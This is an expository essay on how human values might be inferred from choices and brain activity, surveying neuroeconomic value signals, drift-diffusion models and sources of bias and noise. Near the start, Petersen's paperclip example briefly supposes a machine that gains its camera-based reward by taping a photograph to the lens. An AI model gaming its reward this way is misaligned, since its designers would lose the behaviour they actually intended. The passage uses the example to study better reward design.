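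In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) treats a system's connections to the world as the main evidence for what its states mean. He starts with a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or its brain may represent only small dark moving things, in which case it made no mistake. Petersen is sympathetic to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that there may be no definite answer for so simple an animal, but that there are fewer plausible answers for more sophisticated animals. A frog that also needed warmth to trigger its tongue could not be looking merely for dark moving spots. A frog that could smell and hear its prey, remember what it had caught, and leave a pond where it kept catching metal would much more plausibly be looking for flies.

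Petersen applies the same reasoning to goals. Suppose a machine receives a reward whenever its camera shows a pile of paperclips. Its goal may be paperclips or only pictures of them, which it could get by taping a photograph to the lens. If the reward also requires the machine to feel wire going in and hear clips landing on the pile, paperclips become the more plausible goal. He hopes to design AI systems that learn complex values by combining many simple rewards in this way, and he thinks evolution did something similar with people.

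To interpret an existing mind this way, an observer would need to know how its internal states respond to and affect the world through many separate routes. The method assumes that the mind is resourceful in pursuing its goals and tries to make its beliefs and goals cohere. Petersen suspects that any intelligent agent must seek coherence. Seeking coherence is a weaker requirement than being good at getting what one wants, but it still rules out a mind whose goals simply conflict.

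Even correct labels for all of a person's simple values would not determine what she wants overall, because the labels don't specify how to combine those values. Petersen's example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Adding the scores favours Columbia by 20 to 19. Weighting research, comfort and culture by 5, 3 and 2 favours Harvard by 67 to 61, but weights of 3, 3 and 4 favour Columbia by 69 to 61.

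Petersen argues that if people are biological machines, some algorithm in the brain must settle such questions, so the weights might be there to find. But he accepts that a person's mood and the framing of the question can affect the outcome. An observer who found the weights would still have to decide whether they belonged to Raiffa's values or to his mood that day. Raiffa and his wife scored and weighted ten objectives, committed themselves to the result in every way except formally, and then tested it by waiting a week to see how they slept.

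## Valuation, emotion and comparison in the brain

Armstrong made up Need, Emo and Sim to illustrate a point about anchoring, and a brain may contain nothing like them. But neuroscientists divide decision-making into parts such as "valuation" and "action selection", and they have recorded activity that seems to belong to some of these parts. If their division is right, an observer of Ruth's brain could start with a partly labelled diagram.

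### Five processes and three kinds of valuation

Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, divided a choice into five processes:

1. Representation: identifying internal states such as hunger, the external situation and the possible actions.
2. Valuation: giving a value to each action under consideration.
3. Action selection: comparing the values and picking an action.
4. Outcome evaluation: measuring how desirable the result turned out to be.
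5. Learning: using that measure to improve the other processes.

At a party, Ruth registers that she is hungry and that there is cake within reach. She assigns values to eating it and to declining it, picks one, finds out how the cake tastes, and adjusts what she expects from cake in future. Armstrong's three modules all belong to valuation, but a mistake could occur in any of the five processes. If declining never occurred to her, the mistake is in representation, and someone searching her valuation process would find no value for declining. Rangel and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how the brain determines which actions to consider. They offered the five processes as useful but not rigid categories, and did not know whether valuation happens before action selection or alongside it.

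They also divided valuation into three systems. The Pavlovian system assigns value to a small set of evolved responses, such as approaching food or avoiding a threat. The habitual system learns the value of actions through repetition. The goal-directed system predicts what an action will lead to and how good that outcome would be now.

Models of the habitual system come from reinforcement learning. After each action, the system computes a prediction error, δ, and uses it to revise Q(s, a), its stored value for that action:

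δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + ηδ

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, γ discounts the future, and η, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Suppose years of biscuits with coffee have given "reach for the tin" a value of 10, but Ruth no longer enjoys biscuits at all. If η is 0.1 and eating a biscuit leads to no later reward, the stored value falls to 9 after the first biscuit and is still about 3.5 after the tenth.

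Rangel and colleagues illustrate the lag with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then eaten its fill. The goal-directed system lowers the value of pressing at once, because food is now worth little. The habitual system keeps the high value it learned when the rat was hungry.

This is an excellent example of an error that is visible in the internal structure of decision-making. Both systems estimate the reward that will follow from pressing the lever, and one of the estimates is out of date. Calling that estimate wrong requires a view about what the habitual system is for, but not about what rats ought to want. Rangel and colleagues count the signal that corrects it among the best-documented findings in the field. Schultz and colleagues first recorded this signal, called a prediction error, in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. Imaging studies later found matching activity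 in the human ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives input from dopamine neurons.

Ruth's cake is a harder case. Rangel and colleagues discuss a dieter who is offered a tasty dessert at a party. If the situation is new to him, they expect the goal-directed system to evaluate the dessert, and his conflict may be between two goal-directed systems, one concerned with immediate taste and the other with long-term results. Elsewhere in the review, they suggest that the Pavlovian system may control overeating when food is present. Most people would be willing to dismiss a Pavlovian pull towards the cake as an error. On the other account, Ruth had two goals and acted on one of them. The framework allows both diagrams, and in 2008 it was an open question whether any neural marker could reliably show which system was in control.

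The three systems have lasted as a way of sorting behaviour. *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* uses them in place of the older picture of a rational system in conflict with an emotional one. It is less clear that they are separate parts of the brain. Rangel and colleagues warned that the systems probably share components, and that researchers still disagreed about how many there were. Even flexible behaviour, which is characteristic of the goal-directed system, does not prove that a person looked ahead at the moment of choice, because an algorithm that updates its future decisions after each new outcome can be just as flexible.

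### Neurons that follow the value of an offer

The most direct evidence for a valuation module comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006), monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of juice A as three drops of juice B, then it values a drop of A three times as much as a drop of B, and every offer can go on a single scale. Of the 931 neurons recorded, 505 (54 per cent) changed their activity with the type of offer. Fewer than 5 per cent changed their activity with where the offer appeared or how the monkey moved to take it.

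Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of cell in that experiment. Some responded to the value of one of the two juices on offer, some to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and some to which juice it chose. A later study found that a neuron that responds to the value of apple juice does so whether the alternative is grape juice or water.

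These signals affect choices, unlike the module that calculates Ruth's favourite colour. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that animals with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex adjust their choices much less after eating their fill of one food, although their basic food preferences survive. In one human study, patients with orbitofrontal damage were more likely than other people to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, a pattern that a fixed list of values could not produce. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off a corresponding area, and the relative values the mice placed on two juices changed erratically and their choices became more variable.

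An observer recording from such cells would still have trouble telling how large a value is, because the cells adapt to the range of values on offer. The same firing rate can represent a small value in one setting and a large one in another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai see a practical reason for this adaptation, since one person may have to choose between ice creams in the morning and between cars in the afternoon. Similarly, the business students who priced keyboards and chocolates agreed on which things were better even though their dollar values shifted.

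According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, measuring value requires a choice in which the subject gives up some of one good for some of another. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* likewise explains that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to what she consciously enjoys. A neuron is called a value neuron because its activity follows the trade-offs that the animal makes, even if those trade-offs contain errors. If writing down a random number changes the trade-offs that Ruth makes, a neuron that followed them perfectly would also reflect the number's influence, and it would still count as a value neuron.

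The label can also be stretched to cover many kinds of activity. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, who advocate this view, propose that the primary function of the orbitofrontal cortex is to compute the identity and value of goods, and wonder whether any result from the region can't be interpreted this way. They discuss an experiment in which monkeys had to look left or right according to a rule, and orbitofrontal activity varied with the side the monkey had picked. This looks like a spatial signal, but they suggest that it represented the identity of the chosen target, since the targets differed only in location. They may be right, but a label that covers so many kinds of activity is less informative about any one of them.

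*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (Shi et al., 2022) came close to doing for monkeys what Armstrong wants to do for people. The monkeys chose between two juices, offered either together or one after the other. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently, favoured the second offer, and favoured the juice they already preferred more strongly. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex linked each effect to a different stage of the decision. The inconsistency was associated with weaker signals of the offers' values, the bias towards the second offer arose during the comparison, and the extra bias towards the preferred juice appeared only afterwards.

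So internal evidence can separate influences that look alike from outside, but the recordings do not establish that the last of these influences is a bias. Shi and colleagues treat the simultaneous offers as the standard, and by that standard the monkeys overvalued their favourite juice when the offers came in sequence. If the sequential offers are the standard instead, the monkeys undervalued their favourite when they saw both juices at once. Shi and colleagues themselves point out that in most everyday choices the options come one at a time, which if anything supports the second reading.

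### Value signals in human scans

Researchers can seldom record single neurons in people, so they mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Each measurement pools very many cells. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 fMRI studies of subjective value in *The valuation system*. In the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the middle of the lower frontal lobes, activity mostly rises with value. In other areas, including the anterior insula, some studies find that activity rises with value and others find that it falls. An area that responds strongly to both very good and very bad options would produce these mixed results, and its activity might reflect excitement or importance more than worth.

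The first pattern is general. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, note that activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex correlates with every method economists have for estimating value, whether the object is a snack, a lottery, a charitable donation or a political preference. *Economic value in the Brain*, a smaller meta-analysis, included only studies that measured what people would pay in an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. Its 24 studies, with 731 participants in total, again linked willingness to pay to the ventral striatum, and also to parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex. There may be more than one kind of value signal, however. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, distinguish signals tied to one sense from signals common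 to several.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai acknowledge that human imaging studies often find value signals nearer the midline than recordings from monkeys do, in areas with different connections. They suggest three possible reasons: the two species may differ, scanners pick up a poor signal from the central orbitofrontal cortex, and activity near the midline is easy to confuse with activity related to bodily arousal.

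### Predicting choices that nobody has made yet

If value signals appear even when people are not choosing, they could show what a person would pick in a new situation. Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Choice from Non-Choice*. They used a separate task with lotteries to find each person's value-related areas in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex. Then they measured activity in those areas while the person looked at pictures of 20 items, such as DVDs, CDs and stationery. After the scan, she chose between the items in all 190 possible pairs, twice.

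People chose the item that had produced more brain activity 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure was 83 per cent for pairs whose items were furthest apart in the ranking. The choices were fairly consistent, since people changed their minds on only 9.3 per cent of the repeated pairs. When Webb and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found a "startling degree" of measurement error in the scans. The neural measurements predicted choices barely as well as the items' prices and quality ratings did, although combining the two kinds of information worked better than using either alone.

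*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) describes a harder test. Participants in the earlier experiment occasionally made purchase decisions about the same goods while in the scanner, which might have led them to treat every picture as a possible purchase. Smith and colleagues scanned 35 hungry people while they looked at 100 snacks, without telling them that they would have to choose between them later. Of the 35, 27 kept still enough for their data to be usable. After the scan, participants chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack appearing once, and received one of their choices to eat.

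For each person, Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 48 pairs using whole-brain activity, then predicted the person's choices in the two pairs left out. They repeated this until they had predicted every pair. The method worked for just over half of the participants, with an overall success rate of 68.2 per cent. When the predicted probability of a choice rose by ten percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about eight. For the other participants, the predictions were not significantly better than guessing. Averages over the whole group were easier to predict than individual choices.

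These experiments show that brain activity recorded without a choice carries information about later choices, though for one person that information is weak and sometimes absent. Smith and colleagues say that their forecasts "reveal preferences" in the sense of identifying what a person would choose. Perfect forecasts of that kind would complete the unobserved parts of Ruth's policy, such as what she would do at parties she has never attended. They would predict that she eats the cake but would not show whether eating it is a mistake, which is a more serious limit for Armstrong's purpose than the weakness of the signal.

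### Wanting and liking

Some brain signals might be better candidates for a person's values than others. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. The two usually occur together, but he and his colleagues have separated them in experiments on animals. They measure liking by an animal's facial expressions. A rat that tastes sugar sticks out its tongue in a characteristic way, much as a human baby does.

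Rats that have lost nearly all of their dopamine will starve next to a bowl of food, yet they still show facial expressions of liking when somebody puts sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more signs of enjoying it. Liking seems to depend on other chemicals. Rangel and colleagues describe experiments in which Berridge's group made rats show more liking by applying opioid drugs to small regions of the ventral pallidum and nucleus accumbens. The rats then ate more of the food that had come with the drug, which fits the idea that the valuation systems learn from pleasure what to pursue.

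Both signals could be called "value". The label fits wanting better if a value signal is the one that drives choice, which is the test that the studies of monkeys and snacks used. If value is instead how good something is for whoever gets it, liking fits better. Suppose seeing cake within arm's reach makes Ruth want it twice as much as usual, but she enjoys it no more than usual. This gap looks like the kind of internal mismatch found in the sated rat, where one system predicts a reward that another fails to confirm.

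The comparison with the rat only partly holds. In the rat, two estimates of the same quantity disagree, and one is out of date. Wanting and liking are different quantities, so a gap between them counts as an error only if we assume that wanting should match liking. Many people want to finish a marathon or look after a sick parent far more than they enjoy doing it, and few of them would call the difference an error. Liking also doesn't determine whether Ruth made a mistake. She presumably enjoys the cake, but her friends believe that eating the slice at the party was a mistake because of her diet, which is neither an urge nor a pleasure. Rangel and colleagues left open how long-term goals and moral considerations enter valuation.

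### When the price changes the taste

In Armstrong's model, a random number that entered through Emo was weak evidence that anchoring is a preference. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues reported something similar in real people in 2008. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes how people in a scanner tasted small amounts of wine and rated how pleasant each one was. They did not know that some of the wines were identical but presented with different prices. They rated the same wine as more pleasant when they believed it cost more.

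Ratings alone would not prove that the wine tasted better, because people who have just heard a high price may simply give a higher number, as they do when they name a price for a keyboard. The scans are useful because the stated price also changed activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex. In other studies that Rangel and colleagues review, activity in this area follows people's reports of how much they enjoy smells, tastes and music, and it declines for a food once they have eaten their fill of it. Other beliefs also affect this activity. The response to one odour depended on whether people thought they were smelling cheddar cheese or a sweaty sock, and the response to a soft drink depended on its brand.

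Later work broadly agrees. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, again gave people identical wines with different prices, and found that the brain's valuation system and the anterior prefrontal cortex together played a key role in the effect of price on pleasantness. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking* used wines that differed in alcohol but that people found equally pleasant. Activity differed in the cerebellum and the right insula but not in the orbitofrontal cortex, as one would expect if orbitofrontal activity follows enjoyment rather than the wine's composition. But failing to find a difference in a scan is weak evidence, and none of these studies can rule out that the orbitofrontal cortex responds to an expectation of quality without any change in pleasure.

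If the price really did make the wine taste better, it acted during outcome evaluation, while the person was drinking. Armstrong's number entered at a different point, while the person was valuing an object she might buy. Learning would then carry the price's effect into later valuations. If Ruth remembers the expensive wine as delicious and offers more for it next month, an observer who traces her offer will find an ordinary memory of a good wine rather than a number.

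A prediction error would not reveal the price's influence either. Suppose Ruth pays $90 for a bottle of wine because she expects to enjoy it more than a $10 one, and she does, because of the price. Her forecast was correct, so δ is zero. With the stale habit, by contrast, the reward failed to match the stored value. Someone could still argue that Ruth is making a mistake because she believes that the pleasure comes from the grapes, but that argument requires the normative assumption that enjoyment counts for less when it rests on a false belief.

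Armstrong's rule would at least separate this case from the social security numbers. High digits did not seem to change how people felt about the unpleasant tone, but the wine tasters did report a change in feeling. On his reading, there is therefore some evidence of a preference for drinking expensive wine and none of a preference for naming high numbers. But the wine price also resembles the anchors that people might take as a hint, because more expensive wine is often better. An influence can act through feeling and a false belief at the same time, which his diagrams don't allow for.

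### How separate are the parts?

All of this treats valuation, comparison and feeling as happening in different places or at different times. Some human evidence supports a sequence. In *Transformation of stimulus value signals into motor commands during simple choice*, thirsty people chose between symbols that stood for amounts of different drinks. At the moment of choice, signalling increased from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to areas that seem to compare values. As people prepared to press a button, signalling increased from those areas to the motor cortex.

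Recordings from monkeys make the first boundary look less sharp. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options in turn. Once the second appeared, many orbitofrontal neurons followed the difference in value between the two, which is already a comparison. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, also attribute part of the comparison to this region. A "valuation" module defined as the orbitofrontal cortex would therefore include some of the action selection.

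Value signals also appear well beyond the orbitofrontal cortex. *Representations of Value in the Brain: An Embarrassment of Riches?* (Stott and Redish, 2015) argues that so many areas track reward that it is still unclear where and how the brain encodes value. Even studies that agree on the area can disagree about which kind of value it represents. *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* cites one experiment in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how much people wanted a food, measured by what they would pay for it, and another in which it followed how good a bargain the food was, measured by what they would pay minus the price.

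The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories, has studied the whole brain at once. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, the collaboration's dataset comes from 12 laboratories and covers 279 brain areas in 139 mice that all performed the same visual decision task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that signals related to the decision spread widely across the brain instead of staying in a few specialised areas.

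This is evidence against any diagram in which a decision occurs in one box, but weaker evidence against specialised parts in general. The mice were solving a visual problem with a correct answer, not weighing one good against another. A signal can also be present in an area that does not help to produce the choice. Some transistors in the games chip were misleading in this way, and an animal about to move may need to prepare many brain areas for the movement. Damage to an area is a better test of what it contributes, and the results of such tests are much more specific. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex impairs value-based choice, whereas damage to several neighbouring regions does not.

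Brain regions involved in valuation are probably only partly specialised. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compared that region with orbitofrontal cortex in the same monkeys on the same task. About the same share of cells in each region was relevant to the task. Orbitofrontal cells combined juice and effort into the value of each offer, but cingulate cells did not seem to. Only cingulate cells tracked the monkey's eye movement. Cells in both regions tracked the value of the chosen option.

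Single neurons blur the boundaries further, because many cells in the frontal cortex respond to several things at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. If a cell fires more for a valuable offer and also for a movement to the left, it belongs to both valuation and action selection, so sorting cells into two groups cannot separate them. Kuwabara and colleagues found that in mice, the activity of cells that follow value also depends on where the offers are. An observer can still recover the value from a combination of many such cells, but may find a variable that the brain never uses, which is also a risk with flexible alignment maps.

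Imaging raises a related problem, because it invites people to infer a mental process from an active area. How safe that inference is depends on how often the area is active without the process, as Bayes' rule shows. Write A for activity in the area and M for the mental process:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that people enjoy 30 per cent of tasks, and that a brain area is active in 80 per cent of the tasks they enjoy and 40 per cent of the others. When the area is active, the probability that someone is enjoying the task is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46 per cent. That is higher than 30 per cent, but the person is still more likely not to be enjoying it.

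The insula, for example, is active for many reasons. In the studies that Rangel and colleagues review, its activity follows the intensity of pain, the riskiness of a gamble and perhaps the gamble's ambiguity. In other experiments it followed the price of goods and differed between the two equally pleasant wines. If Ruth's insula became active when she saw the price of a keyboard, an observer might conclude that paying hurts her, that she thinks the purchase is risky, or only that she has read the price. Armstrong wanted to label each module by what it does on other occasions, which works only if the module does much the same thing each time.

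## Separating random variation, bias and preference

An observer can count and time Ruth's choices without knowing what activity in a brain area means. Suppose her office canteen offers cake or fruit every day, with the cake in front of the fruit, and she takes the cake on 73 per cent of days. Statistics can separate her average tendency from the variation around it. Working out how much of that tendency is preference and how much is bias requires an experiment or a theory of how she chooses, and usually both.

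### One percentage, many explanations

Odds of 73 to 27 have a natural logarithm of about 1. Noisy rationality makes the log-odds of a choice proportional to the difference in value between the options. If we choose units in which β is 1 and allow for a bias, we get:

log(P(cake) / P(fruit)) = u + b

Here u is how much more Ruth values the cake than the fruit, and b is her bias towards cake, perhaps because it is easier to reach. If u = 1 and b = 0, she likes cake better and has no bias. If u = −0.5 and b = 1.5, she likes fruit better, but the bias leads her to choose cake more often. In both cases u + b = 1, so the model predicts that she chooses cake on 73 per cent of days.

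Watching her for longer makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't show how the total divides between u and b. After 100 days, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the log-odds runs from about 0.55 to 1.44, and after 10,000 days it runs from about 0.95 to 1.04. Any value of u is still possible, as long as b makes up the difference.

An experiment can better separate bias from preference. If the canteen swaps the two trays, the bias should favour the fruit. If Ruth has a preference of 1 and no bias, she would still take cake on 73 per cent of days. If she has a preference of −0.5 and a bias of 1.5, her log-odds of taking cake would fall to −2, and she would take it on only 12 per cent of days.

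The swap measures how much position affects Ruth's choice, but not whether it should. She may be in a hurry and prefer not to lean over the counter, in which case b belongs in her reward function. The swap also does not detect any influence that moves with the cake, such as its smell or her habit of taking it.

### What response times add

The formula treats a choice as a single event, but choosing takes time, and models of the process make predictions about how long. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely for choices between two options, a running total of evidence x starts somewhere between two thresholds, +z and −z. It changes according to

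dx = a dt + σ dW

where a is the *drift*, the average rate at which the total moves, and σ dW is a random fluctuation. Ruth takes the cake if the total reaches +z first and the fruit if it reaches −z first.

*Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives formulas for how often the total reaches each threshold and how long it takes. When the total starts exactly midway between the thresholds, the log-odds of reaching the upper one are 2az/σ². I calculated the values in the table from these formulas for four invented versions of Ruth, with σ = 1 and time in arbitrary units.

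| What happens inside Ruth | Drift | Start | Thresholds | Takes cake | Mean time | Time when she takes cake | Time when she takes fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours cake | 0.5 | 0 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cake has a head start, evidence is neutral | 0 | 0.46 | ±1 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Cake has a head start, evidence favours fruit | −0.25 | 0.63 | ±1 | 73% | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
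| Evidence favours cake, and she is more cautious | 0.5 | 0 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The top three versions of Ruth take cake equally often, so we could not tell them apart by her choices alone, but we could by her response times. When the start is in the middle, the model predicts that she takes equally long to choose cake or fruit, even though she chooses cake more often. With a head start of 0.46, the total has to move only 0.54 to reach the cake threshold but 1.46 to reach the fruit threshold, so she is about twice as fast when she chooses cake. Measured response times also include the time to see the trays and move a hand. If this time is the same for both options, it cancels out of the difference.

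Ruth has the same drift in the last row as in the first, but she is more cautious and waits for twice as much evidence, so her log-odds are 2 instead of 1. An observer who had only the percentages and assumed a fixed β would conclude that she cares twice as much about cake when she is being cautious.

These inferences depend on the model's details. In the version of the model that *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* uses, only a shifted start makes correct and mistaken responses take different times. In the extended version, the start and the drift vary randomly from one choice to the next, which can also make the times differ. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference* shows that a constant bias can look like random variation. Suppose an animal always leans towards the left, and a researcher sorts its choices into correct and mistaken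 ones. The lean helps when the correct answer is on the left and hurts when it is on the right, so the starting point seems to vary randomly between trials.

### What a head start may mean

Even a well-measured head start does not show that Ruth is making a mistake. Her hand may be moving towards the nearest tray before she has thought about either option. She may be repeating yesterday's choice of cake. Or the canteen's cake may usually be better than its fruit, so cake is a sensible guess until she has looked. All three could produce the same starting point and response times.

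In laboratory tasks, a shift in the starting point may reflect a sensible guess. *Cortico-subthalamic connection predicts individual differences in value-driven choice bias* models the effect of cues about which answer is more likely, or which pays more, as such a shift, and someone who ignored these cues would do worse.

Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016), in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, studied how people making choices about taste can favour one option before they compare the two. Twenty-four people rated foods, music and magazines, then lay in a brain scanner and chose between pairs of these items. Before each block of nine choices, they learned which two categories the items would come from, such as jazz and rock. When two items had equal ratings, people still chose the one from their preferred category about 66 per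 cent of the time, and they were 357 milliseconds faster when they chose it than when they chose the other. A second group of 23 people showed nearly the same effects while a camera tracked their eyes, and where they looked did not explain the bias.

A shift in the starting point fitted these results better than a change in the drift, and the best-fitting version made the shift proportional to how much the person preferred one category over the other. The scans supported this account, since baseline activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the valuation areas, was related to the strength of this prior preference.

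Lopez-Persem and colleagues describe the effect as a decision bias that may save some effort. But the head start came from the person's own tastes, so following it may have been reasonable. Suppose someone rates a pop album and a jazz album at 60 out of 100, when her average is 70 for pop and 50 for jazz. If half of the variation in her ratings within each category is random, the best estimates of how much she likes the two albums are 65 and 55, and picking the pop album is correct. Random error in the ratings can hardly be the whole explanation, because its effect should have appeared in the drift. Still, an observer who removed the head start as error would discard real information about what she likes.

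The drift can reflect both preference and bias. A drift of 0.5 may consist of a preference of 0.5, or of a preference of −0.25 and a constant bias of 0.75, and response times cannot distinguish the two cases. The original problem of separating u from b therefore remains within the drift parameter.

Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, found such a bias in the drift, although most theorists had expected a head start. They analysed six experiments in which people judged sights or sounds, such as whether dots were moving left or right. Many people tended to repeat their previous answer, and others to switch, although the previous answer was usually irrelevant. A head start matters most in fast responses, because a long run of evidence outweighs it, whereas a bias in the drift keeps adding up. People's answers were biased even when they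 responded slowly, and how often they repeated their previous answer was related to their drift, not their starting point. The same was true after mistaken answers, and in the two experiments that gave no feedback after each choice.

So something like a habit can look like evidence. Urai and colleagues could separate the two because they controlled the stimulus and knew how strongly the dots moved left. Nobody has a comparable measure of how strongly the cake deserves to attract Ruth. Lopez-Persem and colleagues used people's ratings instead, which assumes that the ratings are free of the bias in question.

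A bias in the drift need not be a mistake either. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, the experimenters succeeded in making participants more or less willing to report a target. If missing an intruder is much worse than a false alarm, a guard who reports every doubtful shape has a bias towards "yes" that nobody would want to correct.

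### Where random variation comes from

The drift-diffusion model contains a random term but does not identify its source, and the source matters for inferring values. Ruth's choices between cake and fruit may vary because her hand sometimes slips, even though the value she places on each stays the same from day to day. If the variation instead arises while she is working out what the cake is worth, her valuation differs from day to day, and a recording of her valuation module would show a different result each time.

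Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, separated these possibilities in a task with a correct answer. People watched a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, at about three per second, and had to say which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each card was weak evidence. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each card supports each deck, add up the support, and pick the deck with the highest total. People did worse than this, and error could enter in three places:

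- They might misperceive the tilt of a card.
- They might weigh the cards or add up the evidence imprecisely.
- They might reach the right total and then pick the wrong deck.

Errors in the final selection would add the same amount of variation after two cards as after sixteen, but the variation grew steadily with the number of cards. Misperception could explain the variation alone only if people were unable to tell apart tilts that differed by about 20 degrees. In a second experiment, where people judged single cards, their threshold for telling tilts apart was 2.4 degrees. In a model that included all three sources, imprecise inference accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the first experiment and 96 per cent in the second. Perception accounted for about 6 and 1 per cent, and the final selection for about 5 and 3 per cent.

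Imprecise inference could still be systematic. Someone who always gives too much weight to the last card makes the same errors whenever she sees the same cards. A third experiment therefore showed participants every sequence twice, at different times and without telling them. Fixed distortions would produce the same choice both times, while random variation could produce different ones. From how often the two choices agreed, Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed 33 per cent of the shortfall from ideal choices to systematic distortions with two decks, and 37 per cent with three. The rest, about two thirds, had no stable pattern. Much of the systematic part was explained by two familiar distortions, which were giving more weight to recent cards and giving more weight to tilts close to vertical or horizontal.

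This is probably the cleanest available separation of random variation from bias, and it didn't require a list of biases in advance. It did require a known right answer, because it measured both as parts of the distance from ideal performance. Repeating Ruth's canteen choices would show how consistent she is, but not whether she prefers cake or is biased towards it, since a steady preference and a steady bias would both produce repeated choices.

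The shares also come from a fast and artificial task. In tasks where people learn from experience which option gives the most reward, researchers have likewise attributed most departures from the best-looking option to imprecise learning, though many had taken them for deliberate exploration. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* separates imprecise learning from variability in the choice itself, and reports that in one of its three conditions people chose more variably but learned more precisely. A single β would combine these two changes into one number.

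Whether variation counts as random also depends on what the observer records. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much of the variation researchers attribute to noise in the brain comes from suboptimal inference. An observer who does not track all the details that affect a faulty rule's output will see that output vary for no apparent reason. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* therefore recommends testing separately whether a person uses the wrong strategy and whether she carries out her strategy imprecisely.

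Under Armstrong's anchoring formula, for example, Ruth offers $22.50 plus a quarter of the number on her card for a keyboard she values at $30. An observer who never sees the cards would record offers between $22.50 and $47.25 and might attribute the variation to chance. Averaging many offers would remove the variation but give about $35 instead of $30, because the cards add about $12.40 on average, while the formula subtracts only $7.50 from her valuation. So treating an unrecorded influence as random variation can leave part of it in the estimate of what she wants.

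### Errors that are worth making

People may sometimes depart from ideal choice to save effort. Suppose Ruth could find a keyboard worth $5 more to her by comparing reviews for an hour, but she values the hour at $20. She does better to buy the first decent keyboard, even though a more thorough search would find one she prefers. *Resource rationality* is the view that people make good use of limited time, memory and computation, so some apparent biases are the best they can do within those limits.

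The idea becomes testable once somebody writes down the cost. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* considers people who predict the next event in a sequence and are swayed by the last few events even when these carry no information. An ideal reasoner would update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying her prior belief by the likelihood of what she has just seen. If holding precise beliefs is costly, the best affordable belief is instead

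posterior ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/(1 + λ))

where λ is the size of the cost. When λ is zero, this is Bayes' rule. When λ is 0.25, the exponent is 0.8. Because the rule applies again after every event, older evidence loses a fifth of its weight each time, and an event ten steps back counts only about 11 per cent as much as the latest one. A person who reasons this way will see streaks in a fair coin. She looks superstitious, but on this account she is economising on precision.

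The framework's weak point is that its predictions depend on the choice of cost. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies the same framework to a person estimating how often a coin lands heads. If precision is costly, she overestimates small probabilities on average, forgets old flips, and her bias fluctuates. If unpredictability is costly, she underestimates small probabilities and her bias is fixed. Experiments have found errors in both directions. People's estimates seem too moderate when they decide about stated risks, but people underestimate rare events they learn about from experience. The paper does not try to establish how well either cost fits human behaviour in detail.

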